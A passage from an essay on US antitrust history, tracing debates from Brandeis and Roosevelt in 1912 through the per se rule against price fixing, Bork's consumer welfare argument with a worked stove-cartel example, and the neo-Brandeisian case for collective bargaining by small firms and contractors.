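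Brandeis also attacked the Progressive platform's promises to workers, the part reformers liked best. *Paul Underwood Kellogg to Jane Addams, October 10, 1912* (Kellogg, 1912) describes a talk Brandeis gave in New York that morning. Brandeis argued that monopolies crush unions, so a party that accepted monopoly could not deliver better working conditions. Kellogg, who edited a magazine for social workers and had worked on the platform, agreed that U.S. Steel was among labour's most powerful opponents. But he pointed out that employers had broken the steelworkers' union in the 1890s, before U.S. Steel existed, and that conditions at some independent mills, such as Bethlehem, were now worse than at U.S. Steel. Competition among steel companies had not protected their workers, and in Kellogg's account of the talk, Brandeis had no good answer to this.

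The other two candidates rejected both programmes. President Taft thought the Sherman Act was a good law and trusted the courts to apply it. His administration brought 58 cases in the 22 months after *Standard Oil*. Eugene Debs, the Socialist, wanted the government to take over the trusts completely. Crane (2015) notes that Debs had reason to distrust antitrust law, because the government had used it against the labour movement and against him. Wilson won 42 percent of the popular vote, Roosevelt 27, Taft 23 and Debs 6. With the Republican vote split between Roosevelt and Taft, Wilson carried 40 of the 48 states. The result was hardly a verdict on trust policy, and Winerman thinks Roosevelt's share may have overstated support for his economic plans, since many people voted for him for other reasons.

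### Knowledge and capture

Brandeis came to doubt that officials could know enough to approve a company's plans. In 1911 Senator Albert Cummins asked him about a commission with power to approve such plans in advance. Brandeis resisted the idea, but mainly because no agency yet had the information. He thought judging a combination might be "comparatively simple" once an agency had collected a great deal of information about each important industry. By April 1915 he was more pessimistic. He told the new Federal Trade Commission that businesses seeking approval for particular deals would inevitably "hoodwink" it, whatever its intentions. In a letter to Woodrow Wilson about the currency bill, dated June 14, 1913, he had likewise warned that following the advice of big business was extremely dangerous, even on its own technical subjects.

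Brandeis's own work is evidence against the broadest form of this objection. His best figures on Standard Oil came from the Bureau of Corporations, which had estimated the company's refining advantage to a fraction of a cent per gallon. An agency that could demand documents could learn a lot about what a firm had already done. A proposed merger or agreement is harder to judge because its effects have not happened yet and the applicants know far more than the agency about their own plans. The objection is therefore stronger against advance approval than against supervision in general.

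Brandeis also feared that a monopoly would control its regulator. He thought no form of regulation could remove the menace of private monopoly and "overweening financial power". Wilson made the same point on September 2, 1912, five days after he first met Brandeis, when he said that once government regulates monopoly, monopoly "will have to see to it that it regulates the government".

Roosevelt's record as president gave them good reason to worry. In 1905 he reached a "gentlemen's agreement" with Elbert Gary of U.S. Steel that let the company correct problems without going to court, and he later extended it to another Morgan company, International Harvester. When the Attorney General considered suing Harvester in 1907, Smith saw a "practical question", because the Morgan interests supported the administration's policies. After seeing Perkins and Smith, Roosevelt told the Attorney General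 not to sue without his permission. During the financial panic that autumn, he also let U.S. Steel buy a competitor, Tennessee Coal & Iron. The purchase steadied the stock market, but one historian Winerman cites estimates that U.S. Steel paid at most a quarter of what Tennessee Coal & Iron was worth. Others describe Tennessee Coal & Iron as unprofitable and badly run, so U.S. Steel's bargain may have been smaller.

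Roosevelt believed that the government was the stronger party in these dealings, but companies friendly to his policies received better treatment than others, as the capture objection predicts. Weaker commissions also risk capture. *Competition for Antitrust* argues that the founding of the Federal Trade Commission followed this pattern, through the business interests in the National Civic Federation, an association of business, labour and other leaders to which Perkins belonged.

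Roosevelt replied that some industries had no alternative. In his August address, he said he would preserve competition wherever he could, but where it had gone and "cannot be successfully restored" the government had to supply the control itself. If he was right about an industry, the only policy available for it carried a risk of capture. The steel industry partly supports his view. U.S. Steel had lost market share without being broken up, so competition was possible, but its surviving competitors included large companies such as Bethlehem. An industry like this was much less likely to return to small firms.

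### The 1914 Acts and advance approval

Wilson began his antitrust programme in January 1914 by asking Congress to define violations "item by item". He also wanted a commission to investigate and advise companies. The definitions proved hard to write. One early draft would have outlawed any agreement to prevent, even indirectly, "free and unrestricted competition", and might have banned many of the trade agreements Brandeis wanted to allow. Brandeis told the Chamber of Commerce that the drafts were not the administration's bills. Wilson changed course in June and backed a stronger commission after meeting with Brandeis, the lawyer George Rublee and two other future commissioners.

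The Clayton Act came closer to Brandeis's programme because it dealt with specific practices, such as price discrimination, tying contracts and directors sitting on the boards of competing companies. The Federal Trade Commission Act created the permanent expert agency that Roosevelt had wanted, with power to order firms to stop "unfair methods of competition". *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)*, by Kirat and Marty, describes this as a partial adoption of Roosevelt's idea. But the commission could not set prices, and it had to ask a court for an injunction if a firm ignored its orders. Congress also left out the limit on corporate size that the Democrats had included in their 1912 platform. *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak, 2023) helps explain this mixture of the two programmes by tracing the growth of public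 regulation in this period to hostility to monopoly.

Businesses had been asking for advance approval since at least 1908. That year the National Civic Federation wanted immunity for any agreement that firms submitted to the Bureau of Corporations, unless the Bureau rejected it. Roosevelt's Hepburn bill offered less. Registered firms would submit their contracts and mergers to the Bureau. Even if the Bureau did not object, the government could sue later, but the court would then have to consider whether the arrangement was reasonable. Agreements that registered firms had already made would become immune after a year. The bill met intense opposition, and Roosevelt soon retreated. His 1912 plan revived the idea of advance approval in a stronger form, while Taft rejected it.

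Wilson's message of January 1914 revived the same hopes. Representative Harry Covington said in May that some big businessmen and their lawyers had welcomed it as a step toward individual immunity. Wilson had to deny this, and the final Act gave the commission no power to protect anyone from a Justice Department suit. A firm could ask the commission for advice but acted on it at its own risk. In 1916 Wilson was still praising the commission as a body that could tell businessmen "Go on" when the Justice Department's lawyers could only cry "Stop!"

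### A few giants or many cooperating firms

Both sides in 1912 accepted some cooperation among competitors. Magnuson (2026) argues that modern accounts of antitrust underestimate how much past lawmakers valued cooperation alongside competition, and Brandeis and Roosevelt both fit that argument. Both men praised German cartels, but for different reasons. Brandeis told senators in 1911 that a cartel left its smaller members "absolutely independent as to internal management", even when it fixed prices and limited output. He was not sure that cartels had made Germany richer, and conceded only that some trade agreements might one day be necessary to preserve competition in America. Roosevelt admired Germany's potash law because the state controlled the terms, and he thought the Bureau of Corporations could use the same method on a single company such as Standard Oil.

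Roosevelt and Brandeis disagreed about whether government could more safely supervise a few giant companies or many cooperating firms. Roosevelt thought a strong enough commission could control either. Brandeis's objections imply that the number of firms matters a great deal. Officials who supervise thirty independent companies can check one company's figures against another's, and a company with a grievance may tell them what the rest are hiding. A monopoly's regulators have fewer sources to compare, and they face a company with far more money and political influence than any of the thirty. The advantage of supervising many firms shrinks if they deal with the government only through their trade association, which can collect their figures and lobby for all of them at once.

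## The case against any agreement on price among rivals

Brandeis and Roosevelt each thought rivals might properly agree on prices in some circumstances. Judge Taft saw no such circumstances, and the courts followed him. By 1940 the Supreme Court had held that neither fair prices nor hard times excuse a price agreement, and that such an agreement is illegal even if the parties don't control their market. Lawyers and economists of the Chicago school later gave this rule an economic justification, which still dominates antitrust law.

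### Reasonable prices and the bathroom potters

The defendants in *United States v. Trenton Potteries Co*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1927, were twenty individuals and twenty-three companies, all members of the Sanitary Potters' Association. They made or distributed 82 percent of the country's vitreous pottery for bathrooms. A New York jury convicted them of fixing prices and of selling only to approved wholesalers. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict even if the prices were reasonable and the potters had good intentions. An appeals court reversed the convictions, partly because it thought the jury should have decided whether the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

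Justice Harlan Stone, writing for five justices, restored the convictions. He accepted that since *Standard Oil* the Sherman Act had banned only unreasonable restraints, but he denied that a reasonable price makes a restraint reasonable. A group that can set a fair price can also set an unfair one. Even if it never abuses that power, costs may fall while the agreed price stays the same, because no competitor is left to undercut it. A price that is reasonable today may be unreasonable tomorrow, so the government would have to keep checking it. Stone also doubted that judges could identify a reasonable price without making "a choice between rival philosophies" of how the economy should work.

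Stone extended Taft's warning by noting that a reasonable price can become unreasonable over time. This is a strong argument against letting courts approve prices, because a court decides a case only once. It is weaker against a commission that could revise prices every month. Stone also left room for Congress to require a different test by law.

Brandeis took no part in the case, and the published decision gives no reason. Three other justices dissented without an opinion. The potters relied on Brandeis's *Chicago Board of Trade* opinion, but Stone replied that it concerned an exchange's rule about trading after hours, which affected only a small part of the grain trade. It is therefore unclear how Brandeis would have voted. He could have condemned the potters without accepting Stone's reasoning, since their share was far above the 30 percent threshold in his 1911 bill.

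### Distress gasoline

The Depression put more pressure on the rule. In *Appalachian Coals* (1933), the Supreme Court let a group of struggling coal producers sell through a joint agency. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, the US Supreme Court (1940) considered a scheme in which large companies bought from small ones, again with the stated aim of rescuing a distressed industry.

The discovery of the East Texas oil field in 1930 flooded the market, and crude oil at one point fell to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners had little storage, and they risked losing their oil supply and regular customers if they shut down, so they kept running and sold "distress" gasoline at whatever price they could get. Early in 1935 the major oil companies agreed to buy up this surplus. Each chose one or more of about seventeen independent refiners as its "dancing partner" and bought its unsold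 gasoline at the going market price. In March they bought 757 tank cars of gasoline.

The scheme worked because prices in a small market determined prices in a much larger one. According to the indictment, sales on the spot market, where refiners sold single loads without a long-term contract, made up less than 5 percent of the gasoline sold in the Midwest. But the majors' contracts tied the price wholesalers paid to the spot price, and those wholesalers supplied about half the gasoline that reached filling stations. The majors therefore raised the price of their own gasoline by keeping distress gasoline off the spot market.

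The companies argued that they had only removed a competitive evil, that government officials had known about the buying, and that other forces had raised prices. Justice William O. Douglas rejected all three defences. He reasoned that if courts considered complaints of ruinous competition, every price-fixing case would become a dispute about reasonable prices. Officials who "winked at" the programme could not legalize it, because Congress had specified how firms were to obtain immunity and these firms had not obtained it. The influence of other forces was no defence because the buying only had to contribute to the price rise.

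In *Socony*, the US Supreme Court also went beyond the facts of the case. Douglas wrote that any combination which "tampers with price structures" is unlawful, even if its members cannot control the market. In a long footnote he added that an agreement to fix prices is a crime even if the parties lack the means to carry it out and never try. Wirtz (1987) points out in *Rethinking Price-Fixing* that the rule began in cases where the competitors together had substantial market power, and that the Court extrapolated from those cases in *Socony*. Kovacic traces the Court's use of the term "per se" to this decision and notes that the Justice Department's criminal prosecutions are based on per se rules.

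The potters dominated their market, and the oil companies included some of the largest in the country, so neither case involved a dozen small firms with a minor share of a market. The Court covered weaker groups too because an agreement may be useful to its members even when they fall far short of controlling the market, as the pipe makers had already shown. If a group can't affect prices, its members lose very little from a ban on fixing them.

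Douglas's claim that Congress had settled the matter was weaker. May (1997), in *The Factional Foundations of Competition Policy in America 1888-1992*, reviews a history by the legal scholar Rudolph Peritz, who finds two factions in the debates before the Sherman Act. Senator John Sherman's side wanted to ban every arrangement that prevented "full and free competition". Its opponents wanted to allow defensive cartels against ruinous competition or against the trusts. The Senate voted 31 to 28 to send Sherman's bill to a committee, which replaced his wording with the older legal phrase "restraint of trade". On Peritz's reading, the new wording left room for reasonable agreements. The strict rule is therefore easier to defend by pointing to the limits of what courts can judge than by appealing to what Congress meant in 1890.

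### The economic argument

In the 1960s the lawyer Robert Bork and the economist Ward Bowman complained that antitrust law wavered between protecting competition and protecting competitors from more efficient rivals. They wanted to discard much of it, but according to *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement* (2025), they considered the rules against bare price fixing intelligent. Bork's *The Rule of Reason and the Per Se Concept* (1965) sets out to explain when courts should condemn an agreement between competitors outright and when they should examine it.

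The economic argument is that a bare cartel does nothing to lower production costs. Its members keep their separate plants, offices and sales staff and agree only on price or output, so they can gain only by selling less and charging more. Firms that merge may also raise prices, but they may cut costs by closing duplicate plants or running the remaining ones better. Since a bare cartel lacks that possible benefit, the law should be harder on it than on a merger. Brandeis, who cared most about the members' independence, preferred that the law be harder on mergers.

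Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge, urged the Justice Department in 1971 to choose the enforcement policies that produced the largest net benefit to society. In *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, Posner (1979) argued that the differences between Chicago and Harvard, its main academic rival, had greatly diminished. The same year, the Supreme Court quoted Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* in *Reiter v. Sonotone*. *The Profound Nonsense*, a hostile account of Bork's influence, acknowledges that antitrust specialists of both parties accepted his objective for decades. Enforcement followed the theory. The Cato Institute's *Obama's Antitrust Agenda* reports that recent Republican administrations gave priority to fighting cartels, and that criminal cases against them reached record or near-record levels under George W. Bush.

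The objective became known as the consumer welfare standard, under which antitrust law judges conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation. But Leslie, in *Antitrust Made (Too) Simple*, explains that Bork used "consumer welfare" to mean economic efficiency, which counts gains to sellers as well as buyers. *The Rule of Reason and the Goals of Antitrust* notes that the Supreme Court has never clearly chosen between the two measures. The choice can determine whether a merger is judged beneficial or harmful.

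### A cartel and a merger compared

Suppose twenty small foundries make identical stoves at a cost of $40 each, including a normal return to the owners. At $100 nobody buys a stove, and each dollar off the price adds 1,000 sales a year. Under competition the price falls to $40 and the foundries sell 60,000 stoves a year.

If all twenty form a cartel, their most profitable price is $70. They sell 30,000 stoves and earn $30 extra on each, or $900,000. (At $69 or $71 they would earn $899,000.) If they merge instead, and the merged company can make a stove for $20, its most profitable price is $60, and it sells 40,000 stoves.

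| | Competition | Cartel | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per stove | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Price | $40 | $70 | $60 |
| Stoves sold | 60,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Transfer from buyers to makers | – | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| Lost trade | – | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Saving in cost | – | – | $800,000 |
| Net effect on buyers | – | −$1,350,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Net effect on buyers and makers together | – | −$450,000 | +$600,000 |

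The transfer is the extra money that people who still buy a stove pay. Lost trade is the benefit that disappears because some people who would have paid more than $40 go without. The cartel and the merger both cause a transfer and lost trade, but only the merger also saves $20 on each of 40,000 stoves.

On Bork's measure, which adds the gains of buyers and makers together, the merger is better than competition and the cartel is worse. The economist Oliver Williamson set out this kind of trade-off in 1968. If only buyers count, the merger is also harmful, though less so than the cartel. In this market no saving could make a complete monopoly harmless to buyers, since even a company that made stoves at no cost would charge $50. But if a smaller merger left several foundries independent and able to expand at $40 a stove, the merged company could not charge much more than $40.

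### If the alternative is monopoly

The table's baseline is competition at $40, on the assumption that this competition would last. Brandeis expected price wars to end in monopoly, so in his view the cartel should be compared with the monopoly.

That helps Brandeis less than it seems to. If the monopolist has the same costs as the foundries, it charges the same $70 as the cartel. Permitting the cartel then leaves buyers no better or worse off than monopoly would, and twenty owners keep their businesses. But if there was any chance that competition would have survived, the ban was better for buyers. If the monopolist can make stoves for $20 each, buyers would be $350,000 a year better off under monopoly than under the cartel. To defend a cartel that charges all it can, Brandeis would have to say what the owners' independence is worth.

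He has a better case for a mild agreement. Suppose an association holds the price at $50. Buyers then value the stoves at $1.25 million more than they pay for them, compared with $1.8 million under competition and $450,000 at the monopoly price of $70. On these figures, a ban helps buyers only if competition has a better than 59 percent chance of lasting. If the monopolist would have lower costs and charge $60, that threshold falls to 45 percent. But this defence depends on the price staying at $50, and Stone argued that nothing in the agreement keeps it there.

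The choice between Brandeis and Bork therefore depends partly on facts. The best evidence would come from following industries for ten or twenty years after a court broke up their cartels, to see how many independent firms survived, whether the others failed because of higher costs or predatory tactics, and whether prices ended up above or below the cartel's. The merger wave of the 1890s offers some support for Brandeis, as does container shipping, where the main lines long set rates through cartels called conferences. *Unified Merger List in the Container Shipping Industry from 1966 to 2022* (2023) finds only one significant merger in the 1970s, when collusion was profitable enough without mergers, and seven between 1984 and 1990, when competition had returned. Its data for 1991 to 2005 include two mergers before a 1998 American shipping reform and twelve after it. But falling freight rates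 and a weak dollar also drove some of the mergers of the 1980s, and a count of mergers doesn't show that customers paid more.

Other evidence undermines the idea that cartels of modest firms keep a trade open. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) describes a bid-rigging cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino that included sixteen of the seventeen active road builders. Builders must lay asphalt before it cools, so they need a mixing plant within about 50 to 80 kilometres, and only two firms ran plants that supplied the market. The cartel's written agreement forbade selling asphalt to outsiders, which protected the members' independence by keeping new firms out of the trade.

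Bork wanted the law to ban price fixing but allow more mergers between competitors. That combination would give the foundries the incentive to merge that worried Brandeis. Hovenkamp (2019), in *Consumer Welfare Imperiled?*, also wants the law to react aggressively to bare price fixing, but he criticizes Bork for excessive confidence in perfect competition and the long run. The law can be strict about both cartels and mergers, and Phillips Sawyer describes stringent limits on mergers in the decades after the Second World War. Under such a policy the foundries could not escape the cartel ban by merging, and Brandeis's argument for letting them fix prices would be much weaker. He could still argue that one foundry might drive out the rest without a merger.

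According to *Using Economics to Improve Antitrust Policy*, economists, with rare exceptions, reject the idea that an efficient market needs price fixing. Bittlingmayer's taxicab market, which had no stable fare, would be one exception. A court would have to distinguish such a market from one where sellers merely dislike low prices, but sellers in both would describe their position the same way. That difficulty is a good reason to keep a strict rule against price agreements, even if a few would do more good than harm.

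### Harm to people outside the market

The consumer welfare standard has a different weakness when a product injures people who neither buy nor sell it. *The State Antitrust Paradox* (Loyola, 2022) describes the usual measure as the greatest output at the lowest price, and adds that this is efficient only if the market internalizes its externalities, meaning that those who harm others bear the cost.

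Suppose each stove causes an average of $30 in fire damage to neighbouring houses, and a $5 guard would prevent it. Buyers won't pay for the guard because it protects other people. A foundry that fits one has costs of $45 and loses its customers to foundries that charge $40. If all twenty foundries agree to fit the guard but keep competing on price, the price rises to $45 and sales fall to 55,000. Buyers are $287,500 worse off, while the neighbours avoid $1.8 million in damage. The agreement therefore counts as a loss under any measure that includes only buyers, or only buyers and makers.

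The cartel would halve the fire damage by halving sales, but each stove would be as dangerous as before. Buyers would lose $1.35 million to prevent $900,000 of damage, so the reduction in fire damage does not justify price fixing. An agreement on guards, by contrast, deals with the danger directly and leaves the foundries to compete on everything else.

Defenders of the standard can reply that antitrust law doesn't have to solve every problem. A safety regulation could require the guard, or courts could make the foundries pay for the fires, and either would make an agreement among competitors unnecessary. This is a good answer where such laws exist and work. But when a new product has dangers that legislators have not yet addressed, an agreement among its makers may be the neighbours' only protection, and the standard does not count that protection in the agreement's favour.

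## The neo-Brandeisian case for collective action by weaker parties

Bork thought the law should be harder on cartels than on mergers. The neo-Brandeisians object that this disadvantages people who have little to merge. A large company can set prices for thousands of drivers or shops, while drivers who agree on a price among themselves may be committing a crime. Brandeis made a similar complaint in 1913 on behalf of small manufacturers. His modern followers make it mainly on behalf of contractors, farmers and cooperatives.

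### What the movement takes from Brandeis

The journalist David Dayen first wrote of a "New Brandeis Movement" in 2017, according to *Finding common ground among antitrust reformers*. Two of its best-known statements followed in 2018. In *The New Brandeis Movement*, Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), places Brandeis in a tradition going back to James Madison that seeks "a democratic distribution of power and opportunity". She also repeats Brandeis's warning that when a few private companies make all the decisions, people lose the experience of liberty, which threatens democracy. Tim Wu, a law professor who advised the Biden White House on competition, took the title of his short history of antitrust, *The Curse of Bigness*, from Brandeis. Wu argues that antitrust law drifted from its original aims and calls for vigorous enforcement to recover them.

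Brandeis expected oversized companies to fail once they lost their unfair advantages. His successors are less hopeful. *Antitrust after Neoliberalism* (2025) describes them as conceding that no law can rid markets of monopoly completely, though constant vigilance can keep it weak.

Khan writes that Brandeis's philosophy prevailed well into the 1970s, but only part of it did. Courts in the post-war decades were strict about mergers, and many states enforced fixed retail prices. But price agreements among even small rivals were illegal per se. The movement's officials did not want to relax that rule for big business. Under Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department sued RealPage and Agri Stats, which pooled data from landlords and meat processors. The argument for relaxing the rule for small parties comes mostly from other writers.

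### Who already has permission to coordinate

Sanjukta Paul, a law professor, makes that argument most fully in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020). Paul begins with a trucking company that has twenty drivers and competes with four others of the same size. The company sets one price for the work of all twenty, and nobody objects. If the twenty drivers instead left and dealt with customers directly, but agreed on their rates and appointed an agent to bargain for them, courts and enforcement agencies would call this price fixing. Yet the same people would drive the same loads and face the same four rivals, so customers, suppliers and competitors would be no worse off.

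Paul considers several possible sources of the company's right to set that price. Property law does not supply it, because neither the shareholders nor the managers of a corporation own the corporation. Contract law does not supply it either, because the same contract on prices would be illegal between separate firms. Incorporation is not enough either. In *American Needle* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the licensing decisions of a corporation set up by American football teams as an agreement among the teams. But since *Copperweld* (1984), courts have treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single firm, although they are two corporations.

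Paul concludes that antitrust law decides who may plan prices jointly, a permission called "coordination rights", and that it favours concentrated ownership and control. Companies have these rights internally, and they also have considerable freedom to control smaller businesses through vertical contracts, as a franchisor controls its franchisees. Separate small businesses that want to act together have the least freedom to do so. Uber, for example, sets fares for drivers it describes as independent businesses, but those drivers may not agree on a fare. According to an extension of this argument on Just Money, a website on law and finance, a few giants in a market can also coordinate through price leadership, in which the others follow one firm's price. The law does not treat this as an agreement.

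Paul uses history to show that the law could have developed differently. In 1890 Senator George Hoar defended cooperation among workers and small producers because they had to make contracts with corporations, which were themselves combinations of capital. In a 1918 complaint, the FTC accused flag makers of acting together to "unduly enhance" their prices. Paul reads "unduly" as a sign that the commission would have accepted a reasonable price, though that is a lot to infer from one word. More recently the FTC has brought cases against associations of piano teachers, skating instructors and church organists.

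The trucking example is hard to answer as a criticism of the claim that antitrust law simply promotes competition, but it is less helpful in deciding which agreements to allow. The twenty drivers start out as one company, so their agreement removes no competition. If they had started as twenty rivals, an agreement would have deprived customers of the competition among them. A merger would have done the same, and a merger of twenty one-truck businesses with a fifth of the market between them would probably have been lawful. The law therefore does treat agreements and mergers unequally, but customers would be worse off either way.

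### The reply to Bork

Bork defended this unequal treatment on the grounds that a merged company may save costs. Paul objects that Bork relied on two meanings of efficiency. Economists condemn a cartel because it makes goods scarcer than buyers want. Bork excused companies because they might make goods more cheaply, a claim about how production works in practice that the law presumes without checking. Using both meanings can be legitimate, because one can add up the two effects, as in the stove example, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the saving. Paul cites another scholar's finding that no empirical evidence shows cartels to be mostly inefficient and monopolies mostly efficient.

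Paul's best point is that it is unclear how much service companies save by being large. A steelmaker may save money by closing a duplicate furnace, but many trucking companies that use independent contractors do little except bargain with customers. Paul adds that even if companies are usually more efficient than associations, the law does not usually treat a second-best arrangement as a crime. Paul's claim that small groups can't show the benefits of cooperation until the law allows it is more speculative. A drivers' association might eventually invest in cleaner trucks, as Paul suggests, or it might just charge more.

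Paul sketches three reforms, all with some form of public oversight. Congress could let firms below a certain size cooperate. Courts could accept market stability and the prevention of ruinous competition as reasons for an agreement, as the Supreme Court did for the coal producers in *Appalachian Coals*. The most radical reform would condemn a cartel only if the law would also break up a single company of the same size and market share, or prevent it from forming. This rule would allow an association of twenty drivers, but it would still forbid one of all hundred drivers in the market if the law would stop the five companies from merging.

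### Farmers, cooperatives and newspapers

The first of these reforms has a precedent in farming. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers process and sell their products together, and so agree on a price, without breaking the antitrust laws. The Secretary of Agriculture can order a cooperative to stop if it uses a monopoly to raise prices unduly. The exemption has lasted a century, but its limits are vague. *Future of Dairy Cooperatives* (2021) finds that it is unclear which cooperatives qualify and that very few court cases address how to control the ones that do. In 2009 a federal court refused the exemption to a cooperative of mushroom producers and distributors.

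Vaheesan and Schneider (2019), in *Cooperative Enterprise as an Antimonopoly Strategy*, want Congress to extend the exemption beyond agriculture. They argue that antitrust reformers pay too little attention to who owns a company. Investors seeking the highest return push a company to gain market power and use it. A company owned by its customers, workers or suppliers has less reason to exploit them, because any gain would come at its owners' expense. On this view, a cooperative can also give small businesses the benefits of scale without a merger.

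Topco was a cooperative of small grocery chains that averaged about 6 percent of sales in their areas. It supplied them with own-brand goods to help them compete with national chains, and gave each member an exclusive territory for the brand. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that dividing territories was illegal per se, even though the division might have strengthened the members against larger rivals. Under a version of Vaheesan and Schneider's proposal, a court would first look at the size of the firms.

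Cooperatives can also exclude competitors. The Associated Press, a cooperative of news organizations founded in the 1840s, let members obstruct applications from their local competitors until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1945. And a cooperative can gain power over its own suppliers. Dairy Farmers of America, the largest American dairy cooperative, has paid to settle antitrust suits brought by dairy farmers.

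News publishers have asked Congress for their own exemption, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let them bargain jointly with the largest online platforms for a limited time. The 2022 version is unusual in using numerical limits to define the weaker party. It covered newspapers and websites with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees, and only for talks with platforms that had at least 50 million American users and met a further size test. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither reached a vote in the full Senate.

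### Workers who are not employees

Workers won their exemption before farmers did. According to the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*, twelve of the first thirteen successful Sherman Act suits were against unions. In 1908 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act applied to organizations of workers. Congress replied in the Clayton Act of 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and it restricted injunctions in labour disputes. The courts, including the Supreme Court in *Duplex v. Deering* (1921), read these provisions narrowly. Brandeis dissented in *Duplex*, arguing that Congress had meant to put workers and employers on an equal footing. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 restored the wider reading. It defines a labour dispute without requiring the two sides to be employer and employee.

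That definition became important when companies began hiring more people as independent contractors. In Puerto Rico, thirty-seven jockeys refused to race because they wanted higher pay and safer conditions, and horse owners sued them for an illegal boycott. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the jockeys in 2022. It held that the key question was whether the dispute concerned pay for their labour, not whether they were contractors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

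The FTC adopted the same test in its January 2025 statement and said it would not challenge contractors who provide labour and act together for better pay or conditions. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya argued in *Remarks on the Issuance of the Labor Exemption Policy Statement* (2025) that Congress had passed the antitrust laws to stop the trusts. *Parting Shots*, a Federalist Society article, countered that the theory contradicted about a century of law. The International Center for Law & Economics warned in *Last minute Biden labor antitrust initiatives may have no future* that it could weaken competition and harm consumers without really helping workers.

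The jockeys' side has the better reading of the 1932 Act, but the exemption is narrower than the movement needs. The FTC lists groups that courts have denied the exemption, including fishermen selling their catch, peddlers of waste grease, and stitching contractors who ran their own machines. In 1970 an appeals court denied it to truckers who owned their vehicles, because they wanted a better return on their equipment rather than higher pay for the driver. Paul's twenty drivers could fail for the same reason. The Supreme Court's 1990 ruling against poorly paid criminal defense lawyers is another obstacle. They stopped taking cases until their rates went up, which is hard to distinguish from what the jockeys did.

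The statement also has little practical force. The commission adopted it by three votes to two (FTC, 2025), and Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, became chairman a few days later. Digital Policy Alert's entry lists it as adopted and records no withdrawal, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, who can still sue. The question may soon affect more workers, since the Labor Department issued a rule in November 2026 on who counts as a contractor under federal wage law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the rule because it would let employers hire contractors "with confidence".

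A private antitrust suit had already limited one attempt at collective bargaining by ride-hailing drivers. In 2015 Seattle passed an ordinance that let drivers choose a representative to bargain over pay, and the Chamber sued, with support in court from the FTC and the Justice Department. Antitrust law lets a state replace competition with regulation if it clearly adopts that policy and actively supervises the result. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit found that Washington State had done neither for Seattle's drivers, and the city later removed pay from the bargaining. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 tried to avoid this problem with state laws that let drivers bargain under state supervision.

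### When small parties form cartels

The obvious objection is that weak parties can do harm too. The pipe makers had less than a third of their industry and still overcharged their customers. The Ticino road builders were modest in size, and their cartel kept newcomers out. Weakness is also hard to define. A trucker with one vehicle is weak compared with Amazon but may be strong compared with a farmer who needs a load moved tomorrow.

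The movement's writers accept the first part of this. An article in The Nation concedes that collusion among small businesses is "not universally benign" and that oversight of farm cooperatives has sometimes been inadequate. It argues that when corporate power is so great, the law can reasonably err on the side of cooperation. That might justify a few experiments, but it gives a court no way to distinguish the jockeys from the pipe makers. Paul answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that the law already chooses who may coordinate, so a different choice needs no more justification than the present one. This is a fair way to shift the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that any particular group should be allowed to coordinate.

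Whether collective bargaining by weaker parties does good depends on how much market power the other side has. Suppose one platform is the only buyer of drivers' time in a town, and an hour of driving is worth $30 to it. Nobody will drive for $10 an hour, and each dollar above that brings in ten drivers. The platform does best by paying $20, which attracts 100 drivers and leaves it $10 on each, or $1,000 an hour. (At $19 or $21 it would keep $990.) If the drivers bargain together for $25, 150 of them will work, and the platform still keeps $5 on each. Drivers earn more and passengers get more rides. But if several platforms were already competing for drivers and paying $30, an agreement to charge more could only raise fares or reduce the number of rides.

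The jockeys and the publishers were dealing, or claimed to be dealing, with a party that had power over them. The cities that bought pipe had no such power over the pipe makers. This difference suggests a criterion, although none of these writers states it in full. People or firms may act together if each is much weaker alone than the party they bargain with, their agreement is aimed at that party, and a public body can stop them from exploiting anyone else. This criterion differs from Brandeis's test, which was whether those who combined had more than 30 percent of their own market. A union tries to sign up everyone in its trade, so a successful one would exceed that figure.

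Public control is the least developed part of the case. Vaheesan and Schneider propose active supervision by the states, while Paul asks for an "appropriate public oversight mechanism" and leaves the details to later work. The Secretary of Agriculture oversees farm cooperatives, at least formally. No comparable official oversees the wages unions demand, though unions lose their immunity if they join with employers to restrain trade.

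### Brandeis's own price agreements

The movement has no single view of the price fixing that Brandeis defended. Khan and Wu base their case on his opposition to concentrated power and don't use his campaign for fixed retail prices. Paul cites Berk's work on Brandeis with approval and goes further than Brandeis clearly did, since *Competition That Kills* defended retail prices set by a single maker, never a common price among rivals. But Paul criticizes vertical price control, the kind Brandeis campaigned for, as a way for large companies to dominate small ones. The rulings Paul regrets losing include a 1964 decision that stopped an oil company from fixing the prices its filling stations charged.

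The disagreement is smaller if the test is which party holds power over the other. A small watchmaker trying to stop a department store from discounting its watches was probably the weaker party, so the neo-Brandeisian criterion might protect it. The same criterion would not protect the National Biscuit Company, a giant dealing with corner shops. Brandeis's rule would have let both companies fix the retail price.

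## Whether courts can judge an agreement by its purpose and setting

If the law is to permit some agreements between competitors, judges must be able to tell the useful ones from the harmful ones. Taft doubted that judges could do this, but Brandeis was more confident. In a 1918 Supreme Court opinion about the Chicago grain trade, he set out what a judge should consider.

### Grain on its way to Chicago

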